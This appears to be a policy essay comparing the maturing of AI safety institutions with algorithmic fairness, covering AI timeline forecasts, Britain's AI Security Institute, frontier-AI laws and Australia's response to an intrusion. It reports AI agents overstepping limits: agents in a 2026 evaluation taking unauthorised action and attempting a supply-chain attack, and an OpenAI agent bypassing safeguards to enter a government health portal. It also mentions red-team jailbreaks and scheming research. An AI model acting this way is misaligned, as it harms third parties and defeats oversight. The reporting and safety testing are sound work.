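The disasters that first motivated the field also get little space at these conferences. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers. Control of untrusted systems, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests, and biological risk together account for 28 papers in six years. There is certainly more work on these subjects, much of it in preprints and company reports. The low count is therefore better evidence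 that academic reviewers have seldom checked this work than that little of it exists.

AI safety has plenty of students but too few people to supervise them. Applications to MATS, which pairs people early in their careers with mentors, have risen roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and getting in is now almost as hard as getting into Harvard. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, wrote with Sarah Wiegreffe in 2024 that the demand for advisers had helped draw academics from language processing into mechanistic interpretability.

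Universities also struggle to keep potential supervisors. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, and Krueger says many researchers believe they have to join a company to work on the best models. The shortage of supervisors will probably outlast the shortage of papers. Someone who started a doctorate in 2023, when interest took off, may not have finished yet, let alone be ready to supervise others.

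MATS and similar programmes can fill part of the gap without universities, but they depend on a few donors. Transformer reports that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. It is unclear how many of these programmes would survive a change of funders.

### The charge of insularity

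Critics say AI safety researchers talk mostly to each other. Many of them live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, share offices and friends, and post their findings on forums where others in the same community comment on them. Krueger has listed the reasons researchers give for avoiding academic venues: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, they don't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they are too busy.

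Juric and colleagues warned in 2020 that research published only on blogs, or withheld for security reasons, would be harder to share and easier to reinvent. Transformer reports that language-processing researchers now complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability "rediscover" existing methods.

A second drawback is that errors may survive longer. One group of researchers has compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, to the experiments of the 1970s that tried to teach apes language. They think scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into what they saw, and that people who fear rogue AI could easily make the same mistake. They want better evidence on scheming because they take the risk seriously.

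The usual objection to academic review is that it is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world". Review in computer science is also often poor, with overworked academics handing the job to ChatGPT. Universities are partly responsible for AI safety's separation from academia, because professors regarded the community as a fringe movement, which gave it good reason to build its own forums.

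These are good reasons to publish before review but weaker reasons to skip it, since machine-learning researchers of all kinds post preprints and many still submit the same papers to conferences. *An alignment journal features and policies*, by the new journal's founders, observes that informal discussion rarely gives a paper expert scrutiny unless the paper is already very popular. They think workshops also filter poorly for quality and do little for a young researcher's career.

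The insularity may already be fading, at least towards mainstream machine learning. Silva found that 97% of 2,182 safety papers appeared at the general machine-learning and language conferences, where strangers review them, and only 63 at the three ethics conferences. But some of the papers at the general conferences presumably came from ordinary computer scientists who took up jailbreaks or interpretability once those subjects became popular, so the original community could remain closed while its topics spread.

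That distance from ethics leads Deepak P. (2024) to a different objection in *AI Safety*. He complains that the governments and companies that took up safety in late 2023 did so with little help from academics, as if nobody had thought about AI and the public good before. By then scholars had spent a decade on fairness, accountability and related problems, and they had several conferences and a journal, *AI & Society*, that was over 30 years old. He fears that "safe AI" will become a respectable label for systems whose harms are less visible. His example is a hiring system that rejects someone for reasons tied to race or gender. If the company doesn't have to explain the decision, the applicant may never find out, and the system can still pass as safe.

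The older scholarship did come first, but safety research also existed well before 2023, so Deepak P. is mainly describing a late burst of official interest. The order in which the fields emerged also doesn't show which problem is worse. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said he considers the possibility of digital intelligence replacing humans a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Silva objects that such rankings depend on who decides what counts as a catastrophe, and that racism has been catastrophic for the people who suffer it.

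Whichever side of that argument is right, the separation means that a researcher who reads only safety papers could easily miss a known defect in a safety method. Silva cites studies which found that detoxification, toxicity filters and alignment training, all methods for making a model's output less harmful, can harm speakers of African American English. Those studies used the vocabulary of ethics, and only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race.

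Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue for defining the field more broadly, partly because people who doubt the existential risk may otherwise resist safety measures they would support for other reasons. IASEAI is trying something similar, and its proceedings include both a proposed treaty against building superintelligence too early and studies of privacy, bias and AI companies' environmental policies.

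## Comparing the projected dates with forecasts of transformative AI

If AI safety matures at the pace of algorithmic fairness, it should reach maturity between 2024 and 2036. The range is wide because people can reasonably disagree about when safety research began in earnest (the mid-2010s or about 2023) and about which fairness milestone marks maturity. Fairness took nine years to get a textbook and an enforced city law, and 13 to reach the date when European rules on high-risk systems begin to apply.

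| Start of AI safety | Plus nine years | Plus 13 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2024 | 2028 |
| 2023 | 2032 | 2036 |

The choice of start date shifts the projected date by eight years, and the choice of endpoint shifts it by four. Two people who agree on the entire fairness record could therefore still disagree about whether AI safety institutions are nearly mature or need another decade.

One of the four dates has already passed. AI safety got its textbook in 2024, but it still had no journal and too few supervisors, so few people would have called its institutions mature. The three remaining dates, the earliest of which is 2028, may be a little optimistic, because the fairness intervals end when a law starts to apply rather than when regulators can enforce it well.

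### What forecasters are predicting

Current AI forecasts run from 2027 to 2050, partly because forecasters are predicting different events.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, spent most of 2026 forecasting the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median, the date by which he thinks an automated coder is as likely as not to exist, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

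In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method that uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the authors track the uplift minus one and assume that it keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. If the current uplift were only 1.04, which he considers something like a lower bound, reaching 19 would take almost nine doublings, and the automated coder would arrive in spring 2030.

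Two other methods, which extrapolate company revenue and the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this somewhat reassuring. But the same three people chose the inputs for every method, and they admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

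Their forecasts shifted again in November. METR had spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

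Five days after METR's report came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

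Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. His version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by November as much as METR's estimates imply. Lifland and colleagues checked the new date with several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors.

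In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) guesses that, if computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the pace of AI progress requires researchers' labour to speed up about tenfold. Progress comes from computing power and better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to make up the difference. Better algorithms in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter about equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Her guess is higher because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

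Her tenfold estimate is close to the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, and polls of enthusiastic users are weak support for it.

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of what the investigators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted material also had several plausible interpretations. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report either.

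The best evidence on the other side comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which finds that AI used internally at OpenAI and Google handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they studied. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not, and worries that some people are now overreacting.

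Other forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In July 2026 the community on Metaculus, a forecasting website, expected the first general AI system in October 2032. Metaculus's definition includes a robotics test, assembling a model car, which an AI that is superhuman at AI research might fail. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia.

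The latest date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) in April and May. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), reports the panel's definition. AGI must beat a top-tenth expert at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. The experts' median was 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100 at all. The panel put the chance of that at 80%, so its chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. (Multiplying two medians from a survey like this gives only a rough figure.)

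Lee contrasts the panel with the *State of AI Report 2026*, whose last prediction for the coming year is "AGI 2027". That report scores its own predictions each autumn, and this year it rated two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But it doesn't define AGI, so this prediction seems hard to score.

Recent forecasting errors give some reason to discount the panel's late date. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months took between six and 18. This suggests that the panel's date is more likely to be too late than too early, although people who misjudged recent progress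 could still be right about 2050.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
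| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Ord, for Forethought | 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |

Only Ord's forecast is explicitly about transformative AI. The other dates are for events used as proxies for it, and it is uncertain how long before or after transformative AI each event would come.

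### Planning for a range of dates

Ord thinks it is a mistake to pick one of these dates and plan for it. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, he argues that because experts continue to disagree, everyone should spread their probability over many years. Someone with a narrow range must believe that equally well-informed people, many of whom have broad ranges, are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly. When Ord was writing, Kokotajlo considered 2028 the single most likely year for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

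Ord's own 80% interval runs from three to 100 years. He compares a minister who picks a convenient date from such a range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for experts to agree would not help, because the uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI is almost here. He wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for an early arrival, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be focusing too much on that possibility.

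He lists founding a research field and training students in AI safety among the projects that take years to have an effect. The chance that transformative AI arrives first reduces the value of such projects less than one might expect. He puts the chance of it arriving within five years at one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, he guesses that it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

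*Broad Timelines* is partly a reply to advice such as *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, a post from late 2024 that assumed AGI by the end of 2027. It argued that the only work that mattered was work that had to be finished before AGI, since AGI could do the rest. It acknowledged that some bets on longer timelines exist but advised discounting them. In February 2026 its author moved the median forecast to the end of 2029 but stood by the recommendations. A student who had turned down a four-year training programme because of the original date might have graduated before the new date.

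The November forecasts suggest that Ord's probability of early arrival is too low, but they are compatible with his argument for a broad distribution. He gives transformative AI about a 10% chance of arriving within three years. Someone who gave the AI Futures Project a one-in-three chance of being right, and took 50% as the middle of its range, would already have about a 17% probability that AI will be able to automate white-collar work before 2028, without counting any other scenario. A broad distribution can put a lot of weight on the next two years, as long as it also leaves plenty for the 2030s and 2040s. Some of the disagreement may be temporary, because the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel six months before METR's report. thezvi has shorter timelines than Ord but reaches much the same practical conclusion, that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or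 if it fails when the crucial events come later.

### The chance of arriving in time

With M, L and T again standing for the year an institution starts working, its lead time and the year transformative AI arrives, the chance that it is in time is

P(in time) = Σ P(M = m) × P(T > m + L),

where the sum runs over every possible maturity year m. For each year, we multiply the chance that the institution matures then by the chance that transformative AI has still not arrived L years later, and add up the results. Forecasts usually come by calendar year, so the formula counts an arrival in the year m + L itself as too late.

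Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI safety has a 30% chance of maturing in 2028, 50% in 2032 and 20% in 2036. On a short-timelines curve, the chance that transformative AI has not arrived is 0.75 by the end of 2028, 0.35 by the end of 2032 and 0.20 by the end of 2036. With no lead time, the chance that AI safety matures before transformative AI arrives is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.44.

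A lead time of two years changes the relevant years to 2030, 2034 and 2038 and lowers the chances. The table also includes a longer curve.

| Maturity year | Weight | Short curve | Short curve, two-year lead | Longer curve | Longer curve, two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 2032 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 2036 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
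| **Chance of being in time** | | **44%** | **32%** | **82%** | **74%** |

Safety institutions may come too late on both curves. The chance is about two in three on the short curve with a lead time, and about one in four on the longer curve.

The short curve is close to Kokotajlo's forecast when Ord was writing. Ord divides that forecast by American presidential terms: 28% before January 2029, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after, and 24% after that. The chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived is therefore 72%, 37% and 24% at the ends of the three terms, and applying the same weights gives a 45% chance that institutions mature first. Ord's own forecast puts transformative AI slightly earlier than the longer curve does. Interpolating between the points he states gives a chance of about 77%.

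The November forecast from Lifland and colleagues puts transformative AI much earlier than either curve does. If there is a 35–65% chance that it arrives before 2028, institutions that mature in 2028 or later have at most a 65% chance of being in time, and perhaps no more than 35%. They would reach those limits only if there were no chance of transformative AI arriving between 2028 and 2036. If the chance that it has not arrived instead falls to 35% by the end of 2028, 15% by the end of 2032 and 10% by the end of 2036, the institutions' chance of being in time is 20% with no lead time.

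The Forecasting Research Institute's panel puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%. If that is right, institutions that mature by 2036 have at least a 60% chance of being in time, even if they need more than a decade of lead time. The disagreement between forecasters therefore affects the result more than any evidence from the fairness record could.

### Testing the assumptions

The weights on the three maturity dates are the easiest part to question, because all three dates come from one field. If AI safety is certain to mature in 2028, the short curve gives a 75% chance that it does so before transformative AI. If it is certain to mature in 2036, the chance is only 20%. On the longer curve, the corresponding figures are 95% and 65%. The result therefore depends largely on the choice of start date and endpoint, especially if timelines are short.

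Giving no weight to dates after 2036 is also generous, since two of the technology fields that Snodin examined were still not self-sustaining after more than three decades. Moving 0.2 of the weight from 2032 to "never" lowers the short curve from 44% to 37% and the longer curve from 82% to 66%. The longer curve drops more because an institution that matures in 2032 would probably be in time under that curve.

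A single arrival date is harder to defend, because a body that oversees how developers train models faces an earlier deadline than a medical regulator. If the short curve describes the training overseer's deadline and the longer curve describes the medical regulator's, then with a two-year lead the overseer has a 32% chance of being in time and the regulator has a 74% chance, even if both mature in the same year. Running the calculation separately for each institution would be better.

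Multiplying the two probabilities is also correct only if the dates are independent, meaning that learning one wouldn't change our estimate of the other. They probably aren't, because fast progress causes incidents, and incidents can hasten institutions. After AI agents carried out several high-profile hacks in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that by December Amodei had set out what he wanted AI legislation to include, and OpenAI had announced that it would allow some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who check a company's work from the inside. These steps don't amount to a mature institution, but they probably would have taken longer without the incidents.

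As a second illustration of how much the link could matter, suppose the short and longer curves are equally likely to be right. With the original weights on both, the overall chance that institutions mature in time is about 63%. Now suppose that incidents bring maturity forward if progress is fast, so the weights for 2028, 2032 and 2036 become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If progress is slow, there is less pressure and the weights become 0, 0.7 and 0.3. The average weights are unchanged, but the chance rises from 44% to 57.5% on the short curve and falls from 81.5% to 75.5% on the longer one. The overall chance rises by only about four points, to 66.5%, because the fall on the longer curve offsets part of the gain on the short one.

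Institutions can also change the date of transformative AI. Since August, the AI Futures Project has based its forecasts on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates leave out any delay that governments or companies might impose. If a deliberate slowdown is at all likely, using those dates in the formula without adjustment will understate the chance that institutions mature in time.

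Fast progress could also delay institutions. It may give young organisations harder problems than they can handle, which Pritchett and colleagues call premature load bearing. It also makes the evidence these organisations need more valuable to a developer's rivals. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic and still couldn't publish most of the evidence that had persuaded it. If such effects outweigh the pressure from incidents, institutions will mature latest in the cases where AI arrives soonest. Swapping the two sets of weights in the illustration lowers the overall chance to 59%.

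## Governments that acted before the field matured

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, five months before the Tokyo meeting that was arguably AI safety's first conference and almost seven months before Hendrycks's textbook became available. Governments hired people who already understood the models, funded them and, in some places, passed laws, all before AI safety was a settled discipline. If this approach works, the years that fairness research spent in its academic stages are not a good guide to how long safety institutions need.

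Fairness is only a partial precedent. New York's hiring law also came slightly before the field's textbook, but fairness researchers already had their own conference by then. British officials had nothing comparable in AI safety to draw on when they began recruiting staff.

### Britain's institute

The UK's AI Safety Institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in April 2023, according to Markson's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*. The taskforce aimed to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier AI. Ministers modelled it on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce and gave it an initial £100 million, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. On 2 November 2023, after four months of building a first team, they made it permanent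 as the AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

The AI Security Institute added 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and its technical team had grown to more than 30 by May, according to its progress reports. By mid-2026 it reported having over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In October the Chancellor promised it another £120 million, almost two years' budget, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). A Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint puts the equivalent American agency's budget at $10 million a year.

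The institute recruits mostly from places that already had the expertise. Its chief technology officer previously led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Many of the staff took a pay cut to join, according to the columnist in Mint. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Xander Davies, who runs the team that attacks models to find their weaknesses, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. He was 25 when the article came out. His team also has an open call for researchers and engineers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*.

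The institute avoided the slow work of training people by hiring those whom universities and companies had already trained. This adds little to the total number of people who can do the work, and some of them might otherwise have supervised students. One rich government can staff an institute this way in a few months, but ten governments trying it at once would presumably be bidding for many of the same people.

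The institute tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and how well their safeguards prevent misuse. It also studies whether models behave as their makers intend, whether people could still control models that don't, and whether models could copy themselves or do AI research on their own. When Davies's team gets past a safeguard, it tells the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. In spring 2026 the team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

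By February 2024, about three months after it opened, the institute had begun testing models before their release. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises the two years of results it had by the end of 2025. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50%. The time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, had increased from minutes to several hours between model generations, though they could still break every system. The government got these useful measurements without waiting for AI safety to have a journal.

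The institute has also survived changes of leader, which is part of the test of maturity. It opened under Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, outlasted his Labour successor Keir Starmer, and now sits in the Cabinet Office under Andy Burnham. Its remit shifted in February 2025, when ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, though they also insisted that its work wouldn't change. The American institute has had more trouble. It has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how recent changes in its leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence.

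Britain's AI Security Institute has had a safety failure of its own. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, the AI agents it was testing took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. On 1 October the institute described the security changes it had made since and the work that remained. This looks like the premature load bearing that Pritchett and colleagues warn about in young organisations. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which have far more money and experience, had similar accidents the same year, so the institute's youth is probably not the whole explanation.

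### Access by permission

The institute sees a model before release only if the developer agrees. The Indian Express describes the institute's agreements with the major developers as voluntary. This arrangement seemed to work well enough for more than two years. In 2026 the American government became involved.

On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a few organisations given Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. A peer pointed out that President Trump had since given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make both models unavailable to non-US citizens, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those restrictions were temporary. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic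 reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

Early reports treated the decision to withhold the model from the institute as Anthropic's, and some British officials saw it as part of a protectionist shift among American technology companies. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an unnamed senior official, who described this as the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model twice in a month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could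 withhold new AI models*.

At about the same time, the institute was still able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name the others, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. He was confident about future access but added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

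Mondaq reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to put the institute on a statutory footing, and that OpenAI thinks the institute should play a central role in any new British regime. A law that made testing compulsory would help if a company refused for commercial reasons, but it would have done much less in September, if Politico's account is right. Britain could threaten to keep an untested model off its market, but Mythos 5.1 wasn't on sale in Britain anyway, and Anthropic would have been very unlikely to defy its own government to satisfy a foreign one.

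A law would also let the institute act on a bad result. At present it can warn a developer and inform ministers, but it can't stop a release. In a Commons debate that Westminster Brief transcribed, the MP Anneliese Dodds complained that the institute's testing had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. Even if the testers had foreseen those images, they could not have blocked Grok's release.

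British ministers promised in October to legislate "wherever necessary". IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies data and AI, found no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers in the plans. The country's most prominent AI bill, which would prohibit superintelligence, comes from a backbench MP and lacks government support. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicts that it will not become law.

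Outsiders also have difficulty checking how well the voluntary system works. The government declined to give a running commentary when asked in January which companies had given the institute early access, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even Parliament has had trouble. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the institute's director, Byrne (2026) protested that his committee had waited almost two months for a reply to its request for a meeting. The date it was then offered fell when MPs were away.

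### The laws and their dates

Other governments have gone further than Britain by passing binding rules for frontier developers. The table shows the number of years to each rule from the two possible starting points for AI safety, mid-2015 and early 2023.

| Rule | Passed | In force | Years since mid-2015 | Years since start of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 10.5 | 3.0 |
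| EU AI Act, enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2024 | August 2026 | 11.1 | 3.6 |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 11.5 | 4.0 |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits | By late 2026 | 2028 | about 12.5 | about 5.0 |

If AI safety had developed at the same pace as fairness, counting from the mid-2010s, it would have had its first enforced law in 2024 and a law covering Europe in 2028. Counting from 2023, those dates would be 2032 and 2036. California's law took effect in 2026, two years after the earlier date for a first law and six years before the later one. Europe's powers arrived before both of its projected dates. Governments have therefore saved a great deal of time if AI safety began in 2023, but little if it began in the mid-2010s.

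The order of events is better evidence of skipping because it doesn't depend on the starting date. New York's hiring law came into force more than five years after the first fairness conference. SB 53 came into force less than two years after the Tokyo meeting and 11 months after the first IASEAI conference.

Lawmakers could act early partly because their laws depended on little settled science. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, which companies can do even if no one agrees on how safe a model has to be. A minimum safety standard would be much harder to write without a mature science.

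Audits fall somewhere in between. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own framework, but someone also has to judge whether the framework is any good. Illinois will need people who can do this by 2028, and Silva found hardly any safety research on auditing. New York's trouble enforcing its hiring law suggests that all the dates in the table are the earliest these laws might start to work.

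### The Medicare portal

Australia had no such law in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into a government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The model had bypassed its safeguards during training, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The government did not find out until September.

The Prime Minister's department led a multi-agency review. A parliamentary committee on AI sent the Prime Minister advice on 12 October, before its full report was due on 30 November. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations, accepted them, and announced that it would legislate (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026).

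Under the plan, frontier companies operating in Australia would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, and allow independent evaluation of their models. They would also have to report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks, and adapt as standards change. All six duties reflect advice in the committee's October letter. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties", and the existing Australian AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise.

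Two months from learning of an intrusion to announcing a law is fast for a government, and it supports the idea that incidents lead governments to build institutions sooner. But Australia has no draft bill or start date. The government hasn't settled which companies count as frontier developers, what an independent evaluation involves, what counts as an incident, or how soon "rapidly" is. If Australia takes about three and a half years, as New York City did to get from a bill to enforcement, the regulator will start work in the first half of 2030. It could be much quicker. California's law took effect about three months after the governor signed it.

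The government took longer to learn of the intrusion than it then took to announce a plan. A better regulator could not have shortened the first delay unless companies were required to report intrusions, which is why mandatory notification is so important to the plan.

Compulsory reporting can discourage companies from reporting incidents promptly, though, because they may be handing over evidence against themselves. New York employers faced a similar choice about publishing bad audits, and some seem not to have published them. The Australian committee's answer was to expand "limited use protections", which restrict how the government can use a company's volunteered information in later enforcement action. The November announcement didn't mention them, but the review recommended exploring something similar and the government accepted that recommendation, so Piper Alderman thinks they may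 still appear in the final law.

### Regulating what does not yet exist

Some people who take AI risk seriously think governments acted too soon. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) looked back on the two years after ChatGPT, when safety advocates tried to turn sudden public interest into binding rules. Much of that effort targeted systems nobody had built yet, such as models that could help with large cyberattacks or agents able to escape their users. Leicht accepted that the risks were real but doubted that regulating them at that point was wise.

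One of his worries was that advocates could lose credibility. To justify strict rules for a future danger, they have to describe it vividly, and their caveats tend to get lost in short meetings and news coverage. If the danger is slow to appear, officials may not believe the next warning. He thought warnings about biological weapons had already left some decision-makers with a more urgent sense of the risk than the evidence then supported.

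Leicht also thought such laws make bad politics, since companies face the paperwork immediately, while the benefit, if all goes well, is that disasters don't happen. Opponents also learn to work together in each fight. California's SB 1047, an earlier and more ambitious safety bill, failed in 2024 and left behind an organised opposition. He would have put the effort into building and protecting AI safety institutes, which provoke less resistance and could speak with authority when the next opportunity came.

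In *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, Frazier (2025) argues that state laws based on fears of existential risk stop companies from experimenting freely, which he thinks is probably the best way to find out how to make AI safer. He wants Congress to prevent states from enforcing these laws.

The usual reply is that political opportunities are rare and don't last. An advocate who waits until the danger is obvious may find that the public has lost interest, or that the damage is done. Leicht concedes much of this, writing that advocates should have pushed harder if they believed the period after ChatGPT was their only chance. His advice assumes that AI will become dangerous fairly smoothly, with some visible accidents before a catastrophe. He acknowledges that some serious scholars expect sudden jumps instead, and that his case is weaker if they are right.

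Less than two years later, agents that escape their test environments are no longer hypothetical. Europe passed its AI Act in 2024 and could enforce the rules on general-purpose models from August 2026, two months after the intrusion in Australia. If it had passed the Act only after that intrusion, with the same delay before enforcement, those powers would have arrived in 2028. Acting on a forecast gave Europe roughly the lead time it needed, though how well it will use the powers is still unknown.

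The politics have gone less badly than Leicht feared, at least in California, where SB 53 became law a year after SB 1047 failed. He was right that another opening would come once the risks were more concrete, and that institutes would be easier to create than regulation. But his preferred strategy has also had problems. The American institute has been renamed twice, and the British one had no legal power to demand access to a model when it lost it.

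The objection also applies more strongly to some laws than to others. A law that requires special safeguards against a particular biological danger could prove misdirected and embarrass the people who pushed for it. A duty to report serious incidents is less risky, because it doesn't depend on predicting which danger will come first, and companies have little to report if nothing goes wrong.

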